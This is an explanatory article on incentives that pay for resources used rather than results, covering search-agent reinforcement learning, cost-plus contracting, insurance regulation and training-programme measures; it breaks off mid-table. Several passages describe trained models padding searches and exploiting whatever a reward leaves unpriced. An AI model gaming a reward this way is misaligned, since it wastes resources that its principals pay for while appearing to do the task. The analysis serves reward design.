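# Rewarding agents for resources consumed rather than outcomes achieved

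## What a reward pays for one more unit of use

A reward for resources consumed is a payment, score or other benefit that grows with what someone uses on a task, whether or not the task succeeds. Examples include a fee that rises with a contractor's spending, a department budget based on the previous year's expenditure, and a training score that goes up each time a language model searches the web. Anyone judging a reward can start by calculating how much it changes when use rises by one unit and everything else stays the same.

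### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes, and a reward can be tied to any of them. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines inputs as the money, people, materials and institutional resources that go into a programme, outputs as the products and services that come out of it, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs.

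Suppose a city hires a firm to train unemployed people. The inputs are the firm's teaching hours, its classroom and the city's money. The trainees' time is also an input, because the OECD glossary says evaluators should count everyone's resources, not only the funder's. The course is an output, and by the OECD definition so are the skills the trainees gain. The outcome the city wants is people in jobs. The firm controls the outputs, but whether trainees find jobs also depends on whether local employers are hiring. If the city pays by the teaching hour, the firm earns more by teaching more hours, whether or not the trainees find jobs.

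The best-known account of such mismatches is an article that the management scholar Steven Kerr published in *The Academy of Management Journal* in 1975. An updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes the claims division of an American insurance company. Each year the company gave a 5 percent raise to workers it rated outstanding, at most two in each section. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and even grossly negligent workers got 3. But a worker who was absent or late three or more times in six months lost the whole raise. Excellent work was therefore worth one percentage point, while turning up was worth four or five. Kerr writes that the company got attendance, which is an input.

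The attendance rule penalized workers for starting an absence but not for prolonging it, because the company counted absences by the occasion and not by the day. Ten days away counted the same as two. A worker on a second absence, and in danger of a third, could stay at home until the first one was more than six months old. Kerr advised managers to find out first which behaviour they currently reward, and he expected the answer to surprise them.

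Such a mismatch is not always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. This is a fair defence of a principal who chose the reward knowing what it pays for, but not of one who never worked that out.

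### How a reward becomes behaviour

Economists call the party who sets a reward the principal and the party who responds to it the agent. In the training example, the city is the principal and the firm is the agent. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, the developer who writes the reward is the principal and the program is the agent.

The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is a language model, which reads and writes tokens (short pieces of text) and can make tool calls, which are requests to an outside program such as a search engine. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the question to the last action. The developer's code gives each trajectory a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that trajectories with higher rewards become more common. Saying that an agent "prefers" sixteen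 searches to four means only that sixteen earn more reward, so training pushes the model towards sixteen.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

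In the simplest version of GRPO, every token in an attempt receives the same score. Suppose a model finds the information needed on its third search, runs nine more and then answers correctly. A positive score makes the nine useless searches more likely as well as the three useful ones.

### Paid, free and charged resources

The marginal reward for use is the change in the reward when the agent uses one more unit of a resource and everything else, including the result, stays the same. A developer can measure it by comparing the rewards of two trajectories with the same final answer, one with four searches and one with five. Searches are rewarded if the longer trajectory earns more, penalized if it earns less, and neither if the two earn the same.

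"Free" describes the agent's position only. Somebody still pays for the searches.

The same resource can change category as its use increases. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains a model for long web searches, adds a bonus of 0.5 percent of the answer reward for each tool call, up to 15 percent. An attempt with an answer reward of 0.9 therefore gains 0.0045 per call. After the thirtieth call the bonus stops growing, and further calls are neither rewarded nor penalized. The same is true of every call in an attempt with no answer reward, since it gets no bonus. *SearchArt* (2026) similarly rewards turns, the rounds of reasoning and tool use in an attempt. Its reward rises linearly up to a threshold, to discourage the model from giving up early, and then stays flat.

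*LightSearcher* (2025) records the smallest number of tool calls in any attempt that answered a given question well enough. It penalizes later attempts at that question only for calls beyond that number, and the penalty grows with the excess. A single label for the whole reward can therefore mislead, and it is more useful to give the marginal reward at the level of use where the agent operates.

### Sixteen searches

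A small example illustrates the three cases. A right answer is worth 1 to the principal. After n searches the chance of a right answer is 1 − 0.5^n, so each search halves the chance of failure. Each search costs the principal 0.05, and the system allows at most 16.

The first search adds 0.5 to the chance of success and the second adds 0.25. The fourth adds 0.0625, still more than its cost of 0.05. The fifth adds about 0.031, less than its cost. The principal wants the agent to stop after four searches, for a net value of 0.9375 − 0.20 = 0.7375.

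| Searches | Chance of success | Net value to the principal | Agent's expected reward, searches free | Agent's expected reward, bonus of 0.01 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4500 | 0.5000 | 0.5100 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.6500 | 0.7500 | 0.7700 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.7375 | 0.9375 | 0.9775 |
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.7188 | 0.9688 | 1.0188 |
| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.5961 | 0.9961 | 1.0761 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 | 1.0000 | 1.1600 |

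Now suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however many searches the agent makes. This rewards only the outcome, but each search still raises the chance of success slightly and costs the agent nothing, so the agent keeps searching until it has made 16. The principal's net value falls to about 0.20. The last twelve searches cost 0.60 and add about 0.06 to the chance of success. All twelve are waste, meaning that each adds less value for the person paying than it costs.

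With a bonus of 0.01 for each search, whether or not the answer is right, the agent also ends at 16 searches. The limit stops both agents there, so the table doesn't show the harm the bonus can do. Suppose searches after the sixth return nothing useful, so the chance of success stays at about 0.984. An agent with neither a bonus nor a penalty for searching earns the same reward whether it stops at 6 or 16. The agent with the bonus earns 0.10 more at 16, so it prefers to keep searching. Its last ten searches are padding that raises its reward without improving its chance of success.

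Raising the limit shows the same difference. In the original example, the seventeenth search adds less than 0.00001 to the chance of success, far too little for a training run to detect, so the incentive for the agent that searches for free to keep searching fades. The bonus stays at 0.01 per search, however many came before. With a limit of 100, the agent that receives the bonus would run all 100 searches and leave the principal with a loss of 4.

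On questions that the model already answers reliably, GRPO can also turn a small bonus into the entire training signal. Suppose four attempts at an easy question all succeed, two with 4 searches and two with 12. Without a bonus, all four get a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a bonus of 0.01 per search, the short attempts get 1.04 and the long ones 1.12. GRPO subtracts the average, 1.08, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.04, so the long attempts score +1 and the short ones −1. A group with two right answers, two wrong answers and no bonus would get the same scores.

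A penalty discourages use. If the reward subtracts 0.05 for each search, the agent's expected reward equals the principal's net value and the agent stops after four searches. In practice, a developer has to find the right penalty.

### Why a trained model is more exposed than a worker

A librarian who did the same task by hand, earning 1 for a right answer, would find the searches tedious. If the tedium of each search is equivalent to losing 0.02 of reward, the fifth search is worth doing because it adds 0.031 to the expected reward, but the sixth is not because it adds only 0.016. The librarian therefore stops at five, and the principal nets 0.72, almost the best possible, even though the reward deducts nothing for searches. With the bonus of 0.01 per search, the librarian would stop at six, for a net value of 0.68. A bonus larger than 0.02 would outweigh the tedium, but real fatigue grows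 with the hours and would eventually end the searching.

Unlike a worker, a model does not tire between its first search and its sixteenth, and the reward restrains its use only if the designer builds in a restraint. Workers may also hold back out of conscience. Kerr accepted that some employees do their jobs well without any formal reward, and called the employer in such cases "only a fortunate bystander". Earlier training may likewise give a model a habit of using few resources, but a reward that favors use will work against that habit at every step.

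Designers do impose other limits. *DeepSeekMath* includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model and caps the length of each attempt. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that, for models that use tools, methods that reward only the final answer typically set a hard limit on the number of calls, like the 16 in the example. An attempt that reaches the limit is cut off, which makes the reward jump and can make training unstable. A limit also gives the agent no reason to stop before reaching it, so it only bounds the waste.

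Reports from training runs fit this picture, with some reservations. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on answer accuracy alone and found that it issued many redundant queries without becoming more accurate. Verma argues that extra searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so their number drifts upwards until something limits it, and that a model will exploit "whatever the reward leaves unpriced". *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) also reports near-constant tool use under an outcome-only reward. But Verma's evidence comes from one practitioner's runs with a fairly small model, and the accuracy-only run removed every auxiliary reward term at once. A separate run that removed only the search penalty was paused at about step 250, too early to draw a conclusion. These reports document the over-searching well, but they don't establish how much of it was caused by the lack of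 a search penalty.

Heavy use of a resource that the reward doesn't penalize is not always wasteful, either. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward for correct answers and proper formatting, and no penalty for length. During training, its responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Guo and colleagues credit the longer reasoning with helping the model develop better strategies, such as checking its own work. They also report that the later model DeepSeek-R1 overthinks simple questions. The reward did not distinguish between extra tokens on hard problems, where they helped a great deal, and on easy ones, where they helped little.

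The librarian's advantage disappears when the resource is somebody else's money, because fatigue limits the hours people work but does little to limit what they spend on a client's account. A contractor whose client reimburses every bill is much like the model with its sixteen searches, or like the model with the bonus if the contractor's fee also rises with the bills.

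## Checking whether payment rises with cost, as in cost-plus contracts

American procurement law contains a test for recognizing contractors who are rewarded for spending more. A cost-plus contract repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee. A fixed fee stays the same however much the contractor spends, but a fee set as a percentage of costs brings more profit with each extra dollar spent. The United States used both kinds of fee in the First World War and later outlawed the percentage fee.

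### From wartime need to a ban

Ragothaman (2023), in *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*, traces one of the earliest cases to 1914, when the US Navy found that it could not estimate the cost of experimental work on naval guns. The war made the cost of ordinary purchases hard to estimate too, because wages and material prices were moving unpredictably and many firms were making military goods for the first time. Contractors argued that the government should carry the risk. In 1917 the Army's construction division spent about $300 million on 250 cost-plus contracts. These contracts let builders start before detailed plans existed and let the Army choose experienced firms instead of the lowest bidder.

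Critics objected that contractors had no reason to keep costs down when the government repaid every cost, and that a firm on a percentage fee lost profit whenever it saved money. The two sides also argued about what the true costs were, and contractors thought the percentages were too small. Ragothaman notes that a 5 percent fee can give a better yearly return on a firm's capital than a 10 percent fee if the job finishes very quickly. A contractor with other work waiting therefore has some reason to finish quickly, but that doesn't give it a reason to bargain hard over the price of materials such as steel.

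The government had already used an alternative to percentage fees in the summer of 1917, when it ordered 22,000 Liberty aircraft engines and paid the six manufacturers their costs plus a fixed profit. Congress barred cost-plus contracts for housing in May 1918. According to Ragothaman, a May 1919 bill then barred percentage fees in all government contracts but left fixed fees legal. Congress included a similar ban in a rearmament law in July 1940, and later procurement statutes kept it.

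The version for civilian agencies, which OpenJurist's *41 USC 254* reproduces under an older section number, also limits fixed fees to 10 percent of a contract's estimated cost, or 15 percent for experimental, developmental or research work. These limits are percentages too, but of an estimate the agency makes before the work starts. If the work costs twice the estimate, the fee doesn't change.

### The four-part test

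In *Marketing Consultants International Limited* (1975), the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had to decide whether an Army contract broke the ban. The contractor, RMG Enterprises, was a broker that found sellers of computer time for the Army. The Army paid for the computer time and also paid RMG a fee equal to a percentage of the seller's invoice.

GAO asked four things about the fee:

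1. Did the parties set a percentage rate in advance?
2. Did the rate apply to the actual costs of doing the work?
3. Was the amount due to the contractor uncertain when the parties signed?
4. Did that amount rise as the costs rose?

The contract allowed two ways of ordering. In the first, RMG collected at least two fixed-price offers and the Army picked one. GAO allowed this because RMG's fee was a percentage of a price the Army knew when it chose. In the second, RMG placed the order itself, didn't have to get a fixed-price offer, and the Army learned the amount when the invoice arrived. GAO answered yes to all four questions for this method and declared that part of the contract void.

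The Supreme Court had drawn the same line in 1945, in *Muschany v. United States*. It allowed a land broker a 5 percent commission on the purchase price because the government had to approve each price before it was bound to pay. As GAO quotes the Court, the danger was a contractor who already held a binding contract and could "pay liberally for reimbursable items". The parties could work out the fee by any method, provided they fixed its amount when the government became bound.

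RMG's fee had a feature that looked like a safeguard. The percentage fell as the invoice grew, and the lower rate applied to the whole invoice, so the fee dropped each time an invoice crossed into a new band. GAO gave the example of an invoice of $24,900, which earned RMG $3,361.50, while one of $25,000 earned $2,750. Working through the rest of the scale gives these figures:

| Size of invoice | Fee rate | Fee at the bottom of the band | Fee at the top of the band | Invoice needed to regain the previous highest fee |
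|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 13.5% | $0 | $3,375 | – |
| $25,000 to $49,999.99 | 11% | $2,750 | $5,500 | about $30,700 |
| $50,000 to $74,999.99 | 8.5% | $4,250 | $6,375 | about $64,700 |
| $75,000 and over | 6% | $4,500 | no limit | $106,250 |

GAO did not think the drops fixed the problem. Overall, a larger invoice still meant a larger fee, and a broker whose order had just crossed a threshold had a reason to let it grow until the fee recovered. For instance, RMG earned $2,860 on an order of $26,000 and would have earned $3,520 if the order had grown to $32,000.

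This case qualifies the advice to measure the marginal reward at the level of use where the agent operates. At $24,900, the next $100 of cost reduced RMG's fee by about $611. An auditor who compared only the invoices at $24,900 and $25,000 of cost would have concluded that the contract penalized spending. When a reward has steps, thresholds or bands, the designer should calculate it across the whole range of use the agent can reach.

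### The same questions for an agent's reward

With small changes, GAO's questions apply to a reward for a language model or any other agent:

1. Does the reward contain a rate, set in advance, for each unit of some resource?
2. Does the rate apply to what the agent actually uses, and not to an estimate that somebody made before it started?
3. Is the resulting amount unknown when the agent starts?
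4. Does the reward rise with use when the result stays the same?

For the bonus of 0.01 per search in the example of the sixteen searches, the answer to all four questions is yes. Suppose the developer instead estimates beforehand that a question needs eight searches, and adds a flat 0.08 to the reward for a right answer, however many searches the agent makes. The developer has still used a rate of 0.01, but the answers to the other three questions are now no, and a ninth search earns nothing. *LexiHorizon*'s bonus for tool calls stops growing after thirty calls, so all four answers are yes up to that point, but the fourth is no beyond it. Billing by the token also pays a provider for use whenever the price of a token exceeds the cost of producing it.

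The fourth question includes a condition that GAO did not need. Without it, the test would wrongly flag every reward for success, because more searching often produces better answers and so earns more reward.

A reward can be inefficient even if the answer to all four questions is no. A reward for right answers alone, which led to the twelve wasted searches, would pass the test. The questions identify resources that the reward encourages the agent to use. They don't distinguish a resource the agent can use without penalty from one that lowers its reward, which requires knowing the size of the marginal reward as well as its sign.

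### One overrun under four contracts

Suppose a government and a contractor expect a job to cost $100 million, but it costs $120 million. The contractor's profit depends on which of four common types of contract they signed.

In the cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contract, the fee is 10 percent of the job's cost. In the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the fee is $10 million whatever the job costs. The 70/30 sharing contract starts from a target cost of $100 million and a target profit of $10 million. The government takes 70 percent of any overrun or saving, and the contractor takes 30 percent. In the fixed-price contract, the government pays $110 million and the contractor bears all the costs.

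| Contract | Profit if the job costs $100m | Profit if it costs $120m | Government pays if it costs $120m | Marginal reward for $1 more of cost | Spending is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 10% of cost | $10m | $12m | $132m | +$0.10 | paid |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $10m | $10m | $130m | $0 | free |
| 70/30 sharing | $10m | $4m | $124m | −$0.30 | charged |
| Fixed price of $110m | $10m | −$10m | $110m | −$1.00 | charged |

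At the expected cost, the government pays $110 million and the contractor makes $10 million under each of the four contracts. A budget that assumes this cost would therefore not show how the contracts differ.

The values in the last two columns also determine how hard a contractor will try to save money. Suppose the managers could cut the job's cost by $1 million by bargaining hard with suppliers for a month, and that this would cost the firm $400,000 it could not bill to the government. The effort is worth making because it saves more than it costs. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps the whole $1 million, so it makes the effort. Under 70/30 sharing, it keeps only $300,000, which is less than the bargaining costs, so it does not. With a fixed fee it keeps nothing, and with a percentage fee it would also lose $100,000 of profit.

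The American ban on percentage fees removes a contractor's reward for spending more. But a fixed fee doesn't reward the contractor for spending less, so its restraint depends on its conscience, its reputation and the government's auditors.

### An insurance rule with the same arithmetic

A payment rule can reward higher costs without looking like a cost-plus contract. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, requires insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-employer markets, and 85 percent in the large-employer market. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. The rule was meant to stop insurers from keeping too much of the premium for administration and profit.

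An insurer that pays claims of C can charge premiums of at most C divided by 0.8, or 1.25C, which leaves a margin of at most 0.25C for administration and profit. Claims of $80 allow a margin of $20, and claims of $88 allow $22. The rule limits the margin as a share of claims but not in dollars, so the limit rises by 25 cents for each extra dollar of claims. The insurer gains those 25 cents only if customers will pay the higher premium.

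Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, give the example of an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and cannot raise them. The insurer keeps $20 whether it pays $75 in claims and refunds $5, pays $79 and refunds $1, or pays $80 and refunds nothing. Below the $80 threshold, an extra dollar of claims therefore costs the insurer nothing, and it has to bear the full administrative cost of reducing claims without keeping any of the savings. Above the threshold, it pays for every extra dollar of claims itself.

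The insurance rule closely resembles older utility regulation. For decades, American regulators let electricity companies earn a return on what they spent, and in 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this distorts a company's choice of inputs. *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017), an earlier version of the study, shows that the insurance rule produces Averch and Johnson's model with a single input. Electricity regulators could at least refuse to count imprudent spending, but nobody had that power over insurers' claims.

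Cicala and colleagues used insurers' annual financial reports from 2005 to 2013, which separate each company's business by state and type of market. They compared insurers that had habitually spent less than the required share with insurers that already complied, before and after the rule took effect in 2011. This design is called difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, any new gap between them is the effect of the rule. They judged each insurer by its average over the five years before the reform, because a single unusually low year might have corrected itself anyway. They stopped at 2013 because much larger changes to the insurance market began in 2014.

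Claims rose by about 7 percent among the affected insurers in the individual market and by about 2 percent in the group market. Cicala and colleagues call the group estimate imprecise, partly because the reports combine small and large employers, whose thresholds differ. Premiums did not measurably change. The share of premiums that an insurer spent on claims rose by nearly as much as it had fallen short of the threshold, and the rise began abruptly when the rule took effect.

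An insurer could also have complied on paper by relabelling administrative costs as medical ones. The American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019) reports early efforts to do this, such as lobbying to count nurses' telephone hotlines towards the 80 percent. But Cicala and colleagues found that administrative spending fell by far too little to explain the rise in claims.

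These results fit the case in which claims cost insurers nothing better than the one in which insurers inflate claims to justify higher premiums. Claims rose while premiums stayed flat, so the affected insurers' margins shrank. These insurers seem to have worked less hard to hold claims down once the savings went to somebody else. The cap reduced margins as intended, but customers did not get the lower premiums the government had hoped for.

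The study measures how insurers below the threshold changed relative to the others, so it cannot detect any effect the reform had on the whole industry. The five-year average is only a rough guide to what an insurer would have spent without the rule, which probably makes the estimates somewhat too small.

Higher claims are not necessarily waste. An insurer's claims rise if it pays hospitals more for the same treatment or if it covers a larger share of its customers' bills. Marone told the American Economic Association that, "in all likelihood", part of the increase had lowered what patients paid themselves. Cicala and colleagues lacked strong evidence on total medical spending, which includes patients' own payments, and they declined to judge whether the public gained or lost. The finding is strong evidence that firms respond to an unintended marginal reward, but much weaker evidence that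 the extra money achieved nothing.

The agency that administers the rule cited refunds and higher spending shares as signs of success, but these figures were a poor guide to whether insurers had cut their prices. Refunds fell after the first year, yet an insurer can avoid owing one either by cutting its prices or by letting its claims rise to 80 percent of premiums. Analysts could tell which had happened only by comparing claims and premiums.

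### Why governments still repay costs

Economists have given two main reasons for not always using fixed prices (the bottom row of the table), even though they are the obvious remedy for the waste that paying for cost can invite.

One reason to repay a contractor's costs is that the government may not know how efficient the contractor is. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole considered a regulator that can see what a job cost but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it worked. Suppose an efficient firm can do a job for $90 million and an inefficient one for $120 million, and the government can't tell which it is dealing with. Either firm would accept a price of $120 million, but the efficient one would make a $30 million profit. A price of $100 million would reduce that profit, but an inefficient firm would turn the job down. Repaying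 costs avoids both problems but gives neither firm a reason to economize.

Laffont and Tirole propose a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price, and less efficient firms choose contracts that repay part of their costs. An efficient firm might pretend to be inefficient to get a generous cost target and keep the savings. Sharing the savings with the government makes this less profitable, but it also weakens the incentive for firms that really are inefficient to cut costs. No contract on the menu gives a firm more profit for a higher cost. The theory therefore supports the two middle rows of the table but not the top one.

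This argument applies only partly to a trained model, because a developer doesn't have to leave a model any profit. The second reason applies better. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis argued in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001) that in construction the buyer and the builder are often equally unsure what the job will turn out to need. A fixed price encourages the builder to economize on the job as specified, but each change to the specification then requires a new negotiation. Under cost reimbursement, the builder does the changed work and sends the bill. In their model, fixed prices with detailed designs suit simple jobs, and cost reimbursement with less complete designs suits complex ones. The Army's construction work of 1917, which started before the plans were ready, fits the second description, as does a question whose difficulty a developer cannot judge until an agent has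 begun to work on it.

Lawyers who advise contractors predict much the same. In *Fixed Price, First Choice*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fuentes, Roth and colleagues (2026) expect firms asked for a fixed price on vague work to raise their bids, narrow what they promise or decline to bid. They also expect more disputes over whether a later request was part of the original job. Their clients have an interest in the question, but their reasoning agrees with Bajari and Tadelis that a fixed price does not remove the uncertainty and that the buyer pays for it in advance.

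### What happened when prices were fixed

Boeing developed the KC-46, a military aircraft that refuels others in flight, under a contract that fixed a maximum price for uncertain work. Under the 2011 contract, the US Air Force and Boeing would share overruns up to a ceiling of $4.9 billion, above which Boeing would pay every further dollar itself. Boeing had to redesign wiring and later agreed to replace the camera system that operators use to guide the refuelling boom. The first aircraft arrived in January 2019, well behind schedule, and by 2024 Boeing had reported losses of more than $7 billion on the programme.

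The ceiling protected the Air Force from most of those costs, but not from late aircraft or faulty equipment. Boeing's managers have since become wary of bidding fixed prices for development work. The incentive may still have held costs down, since nobody knows what the same aircraft would have cost under reimbursement. But the case shows that making a contractor pay for every dollar of an overrun cannot make a difficult job cheap, and that a contractor can badly underestimate a job even when its own money is at stake.

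A sharing contract has a different weakness, because the contractor helps set the target. Under the 70/30 contract in the table, a contractor might persuade the government to accept a target cost of $110 million for a job that will really cost $100 million. The contractor then finishes $10 million under target and collects 30 percent of the difference, raising its profit from $10 million to $13 million. The government records a saving, even though the job cost no less than it would have with an accurate target.

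Two early studies of American defence contracts, Irving N. Fisher's *Cost Incentives and Contract Outcomes* (1966) and John Cross's *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts* (1968), considered why contracts with cost incentives so often cost less than their targets. Both raised the possibility that contractors had negotiated high targets rather than cut costs. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs a cost estimate that the contractor could not influence. The same applies to rewarding an agent whose past use of resources determines its allowance, such as a department that spends the last of an expiring budget to protect the next one.

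### Executive Order 14402

On April 30, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14402 (White House, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, 2026), which makes fixed-price contracts the default for US federal agencies. The order criticizes cost reimbursement for "providing little incentive to control costs", which is accurate when the contractor earns a fixed fee, which stays the same whether costs rise or fall. The order also cites the roughly $120 billion that the government committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. This figure is the size of the contracts, not an estimate of waste.

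Under the order, a contracting officer who wants any other kind of contract must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. Large contracts of this kind also need the head's written approval. The threshold is $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. Emergency work is exempt from this approval, and so are research and the development of major systems before production. The research and development exemption covers the kind of work on which Boeing lost money, and on which Bajari and Tadelis would expect fixed prices to do worst.

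The preference is long-standing. Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, but It Often Rhymes* (2026) calls the change "not 'revolutionary'", and Fuentes and colleagues point out that federal law already barred cost-type contracts for commercial products and services. The order extends the preference to other purchases and makes exceptions harder to get.

The order also gave each agency 90 days, until July 29, to review its ten largest contracts without fixed prices and try to renegotiate them. On July 1 the council that writes the federal procurement rules published new contract language, and the official notice, *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026), announced related training. The accompanying guidance, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), applied the approval requirement to new invitations to bid from July 15. Existing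 contracts with at least 18 months left also need approval, but agencies have until July 2027 to give it.

In an alert titled *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), the law firm Wiley predicted delays for contracts that need approval and asked whether agencies would threaten not to extend contracts in order to renegotiate their prices. In September the council began turning the temporary language into permanent regulation. The proposals included the part of the rules on contract types and were open for public comment until October 19, according to a later Wiley alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. These documents cover procedure and give no figures on whether the government now pays less or gets better work, and a count of converted contracts would not show either.

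The order treats a fixed price as the opposite of paying for cost, but some fixed-price contracts pay for effort. In a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, the government pays a set sum for a set amount of work over a set period, on a task that it can describe only in general terms. In the new rules, Rhodes and colleagues put these contracts under the same approval requirement as cost reimbursement. Agencies may use them only if they are reasonably assured that less effort would not achieve the result. Without that condition, an agency could replace a cost-reimbursement contract with one of these, report a fixed price and still pay for hours.

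## Choosing whether to measure inputs, outputs or outcomes

A fixed price settles how much a principal pays, but the principal still has to decide what to count. A city can agree a fixed price for a thousand hours of teaching, for a finished course or for each trainee who finds work. Three questions help with the choice:

1. Can the principal measure the outcome soon enough to pay for it, or to train a model on it?
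2. How much of the outcome does the agent control?
3. How could the agent raise the measure without improving the outcome?

If the outcome is quick to measure, mostly under the agent's control and hard to fake, the principal should reward it, because it is what the principal wants. If any of these conditions is not met, the principal has reason to fix the outcome measure or to reward outputs or inputs instead.

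### Outcomes that arrive too late

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme, which ran from 1982 to 2000, became the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged workers in the United States. Congress wanted lasting increases in trainees' employment and earnings, but measuring those takes years and requires comparing trainees with similar people who had no training. The government therefore rewarded training centres for figures it could get quickly, mainly the share of trainees with a job when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and their wages. A centre that did well on these measures could increase its regular budget by 20 to 30 percent.

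*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) examined whether the quick measures predicted lasting gains. It used data from an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centres. In the experiment, evaluators randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group barred from it for 18 months. The economists sorted the applicants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and receipt of welfare. They estimated how much each group gained from the programme over 18 and 30 months, then compared those gains with the group's results on the quick measures.

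They found almost no relationship between the quick measures and earnings gains. In one comparison, hourly wages at exit accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in earnings gains. In many others the relationship was negative, so groups that looked better on the quick measure had gained less. Waiting 13 weeks before measuring usually made the predictions worse. The main exception was men's employment at 13 weeks, which had some positive relationship with their earnings gains. Sampling error in the estimated gains lowers figures like the 3 percent, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

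One likely reason is that good training leads some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. Heckman and colleagues also reviewed five other studies, whose results ranged from mixed to strongly negative. The study with the most favourable results covered a programme that trained people for a single occupation, and such training rarely leads to further study.

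A principal who wants to pay for an early measure should therefore test it against gains, as these economists did. Testing it against later results is easier but can mislead, because people who have a job at the end of a course will often have one three years later whether or not the course helped them. The principal should also repeat the test after the payments start. A later chapter, *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011), points out that a measure can become less reliable once staff look for every way to raise it, including ways that do nothing for trainees.

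### Outcomes the agent only partly controls

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) models a principal who cannot see how hard an agent works. The agent dislikes risk, so a contract that makes pay depend on luck costs the principal more. Holmström's result, now called the informativeness principle, is that an additional measure is worth using if, and only if, it provides information about the agent's effort that the outcome doesn't already provide.

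Suppose a city pays a firm to train 100 people, and the number who find jobs depends on the teaching and on the local economy:

| | Normal year | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Firm teaches well | 60 find jobs | 40 find jobs |
| Firm teaches badly | 40 find jobs | 20 find jobs |

If 40 trainees find jobs, the firm may have taught well in a slump or badly in a normal year. The contract should take the local unemployment rate into account, even though the firm has no influence over it, because the rate would show which of these happened. Under JTPA, states could similarly use a formula to adjust a centre's targets for local economic conditions and the kind of people it served.

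A record of the firm's teaching would also help if the city had no good figures on the local economy, so a principal who cares only about outcomes can still have a reason to look at inputs. The record would add nothing if placements depended only on the teaching.

The principle shows that a measure has some value but not how much weight to give it, and it assumes that the agent can't fake the measure. Once the city pays by the hour, the firm has a reason to pad its teaching hours, so they are no longer good evidence of effort.

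Luck makes a language model more expensive to train, even though the model doesn't need extra pay for bearing risk. Suppose a better way of searching raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 55 percent, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A developer would need about 800 attempts with each method before the difference in average reward was twice the typical error due to chance.

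New Zealand held officials accountable for what they could control. Its Public Finance Act of 1989 replaced budgets for inputs, such as salaries and travel, with budgets for outputs, such as inspections and policy advice. Department heads were responsible for delivering the outputs at an agreed quantity, quality and price, while ministers were responsible for choosing outputs that would lead to the outcomes they wanted. The reasoning was that an official can promise a number of inspections, but public health and crime depend on so much else that an official who misses a target can always blame something outside the department.

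The drawback is that a department can deliver every output without improving any outcome. In *The Spirit of Reform* (1996), Allen Schick wrote that he thought New Zealand's reforms had made the government more efficient, but he warned that managers might treat the list of outputs as a checklist and neglect whatever it left out. Later governments moved part of the way back towards outcomes. In 2012 New Zealand set ten targets for results, one of which was to reduce rheumatic fever, a disease that can follow an untreated throat infection. A clinic can control how many throat swabs it takes, but swabbing helps prevent the disease only if infected children then get antibiotics.

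Paying for outcomes also leaves the agent free to find a better method. Paying for outputs or inputs makes sense only if the principal already has a good idea of what works. In *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, Barnow accepts measuring how an agent works, rather than what it achieves, when particular practices are known to be more effective or cheaper than the alternatives.

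### Paying pupils to read and clinics to follow good practice

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports on several field experiments in 203 schools across three American cities. About half of the schools paid their pupils for a year. In Dallas, seven- and eight-year-olds earned $2 for each book they read. In New York, pupils earned money for their scores on ten practice tests, and in Chicago for their grades. Fryer then compared the paying and non-paying schools on separate tests that earned the pupils nothing.

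| City and grade | What pupils were paid for | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
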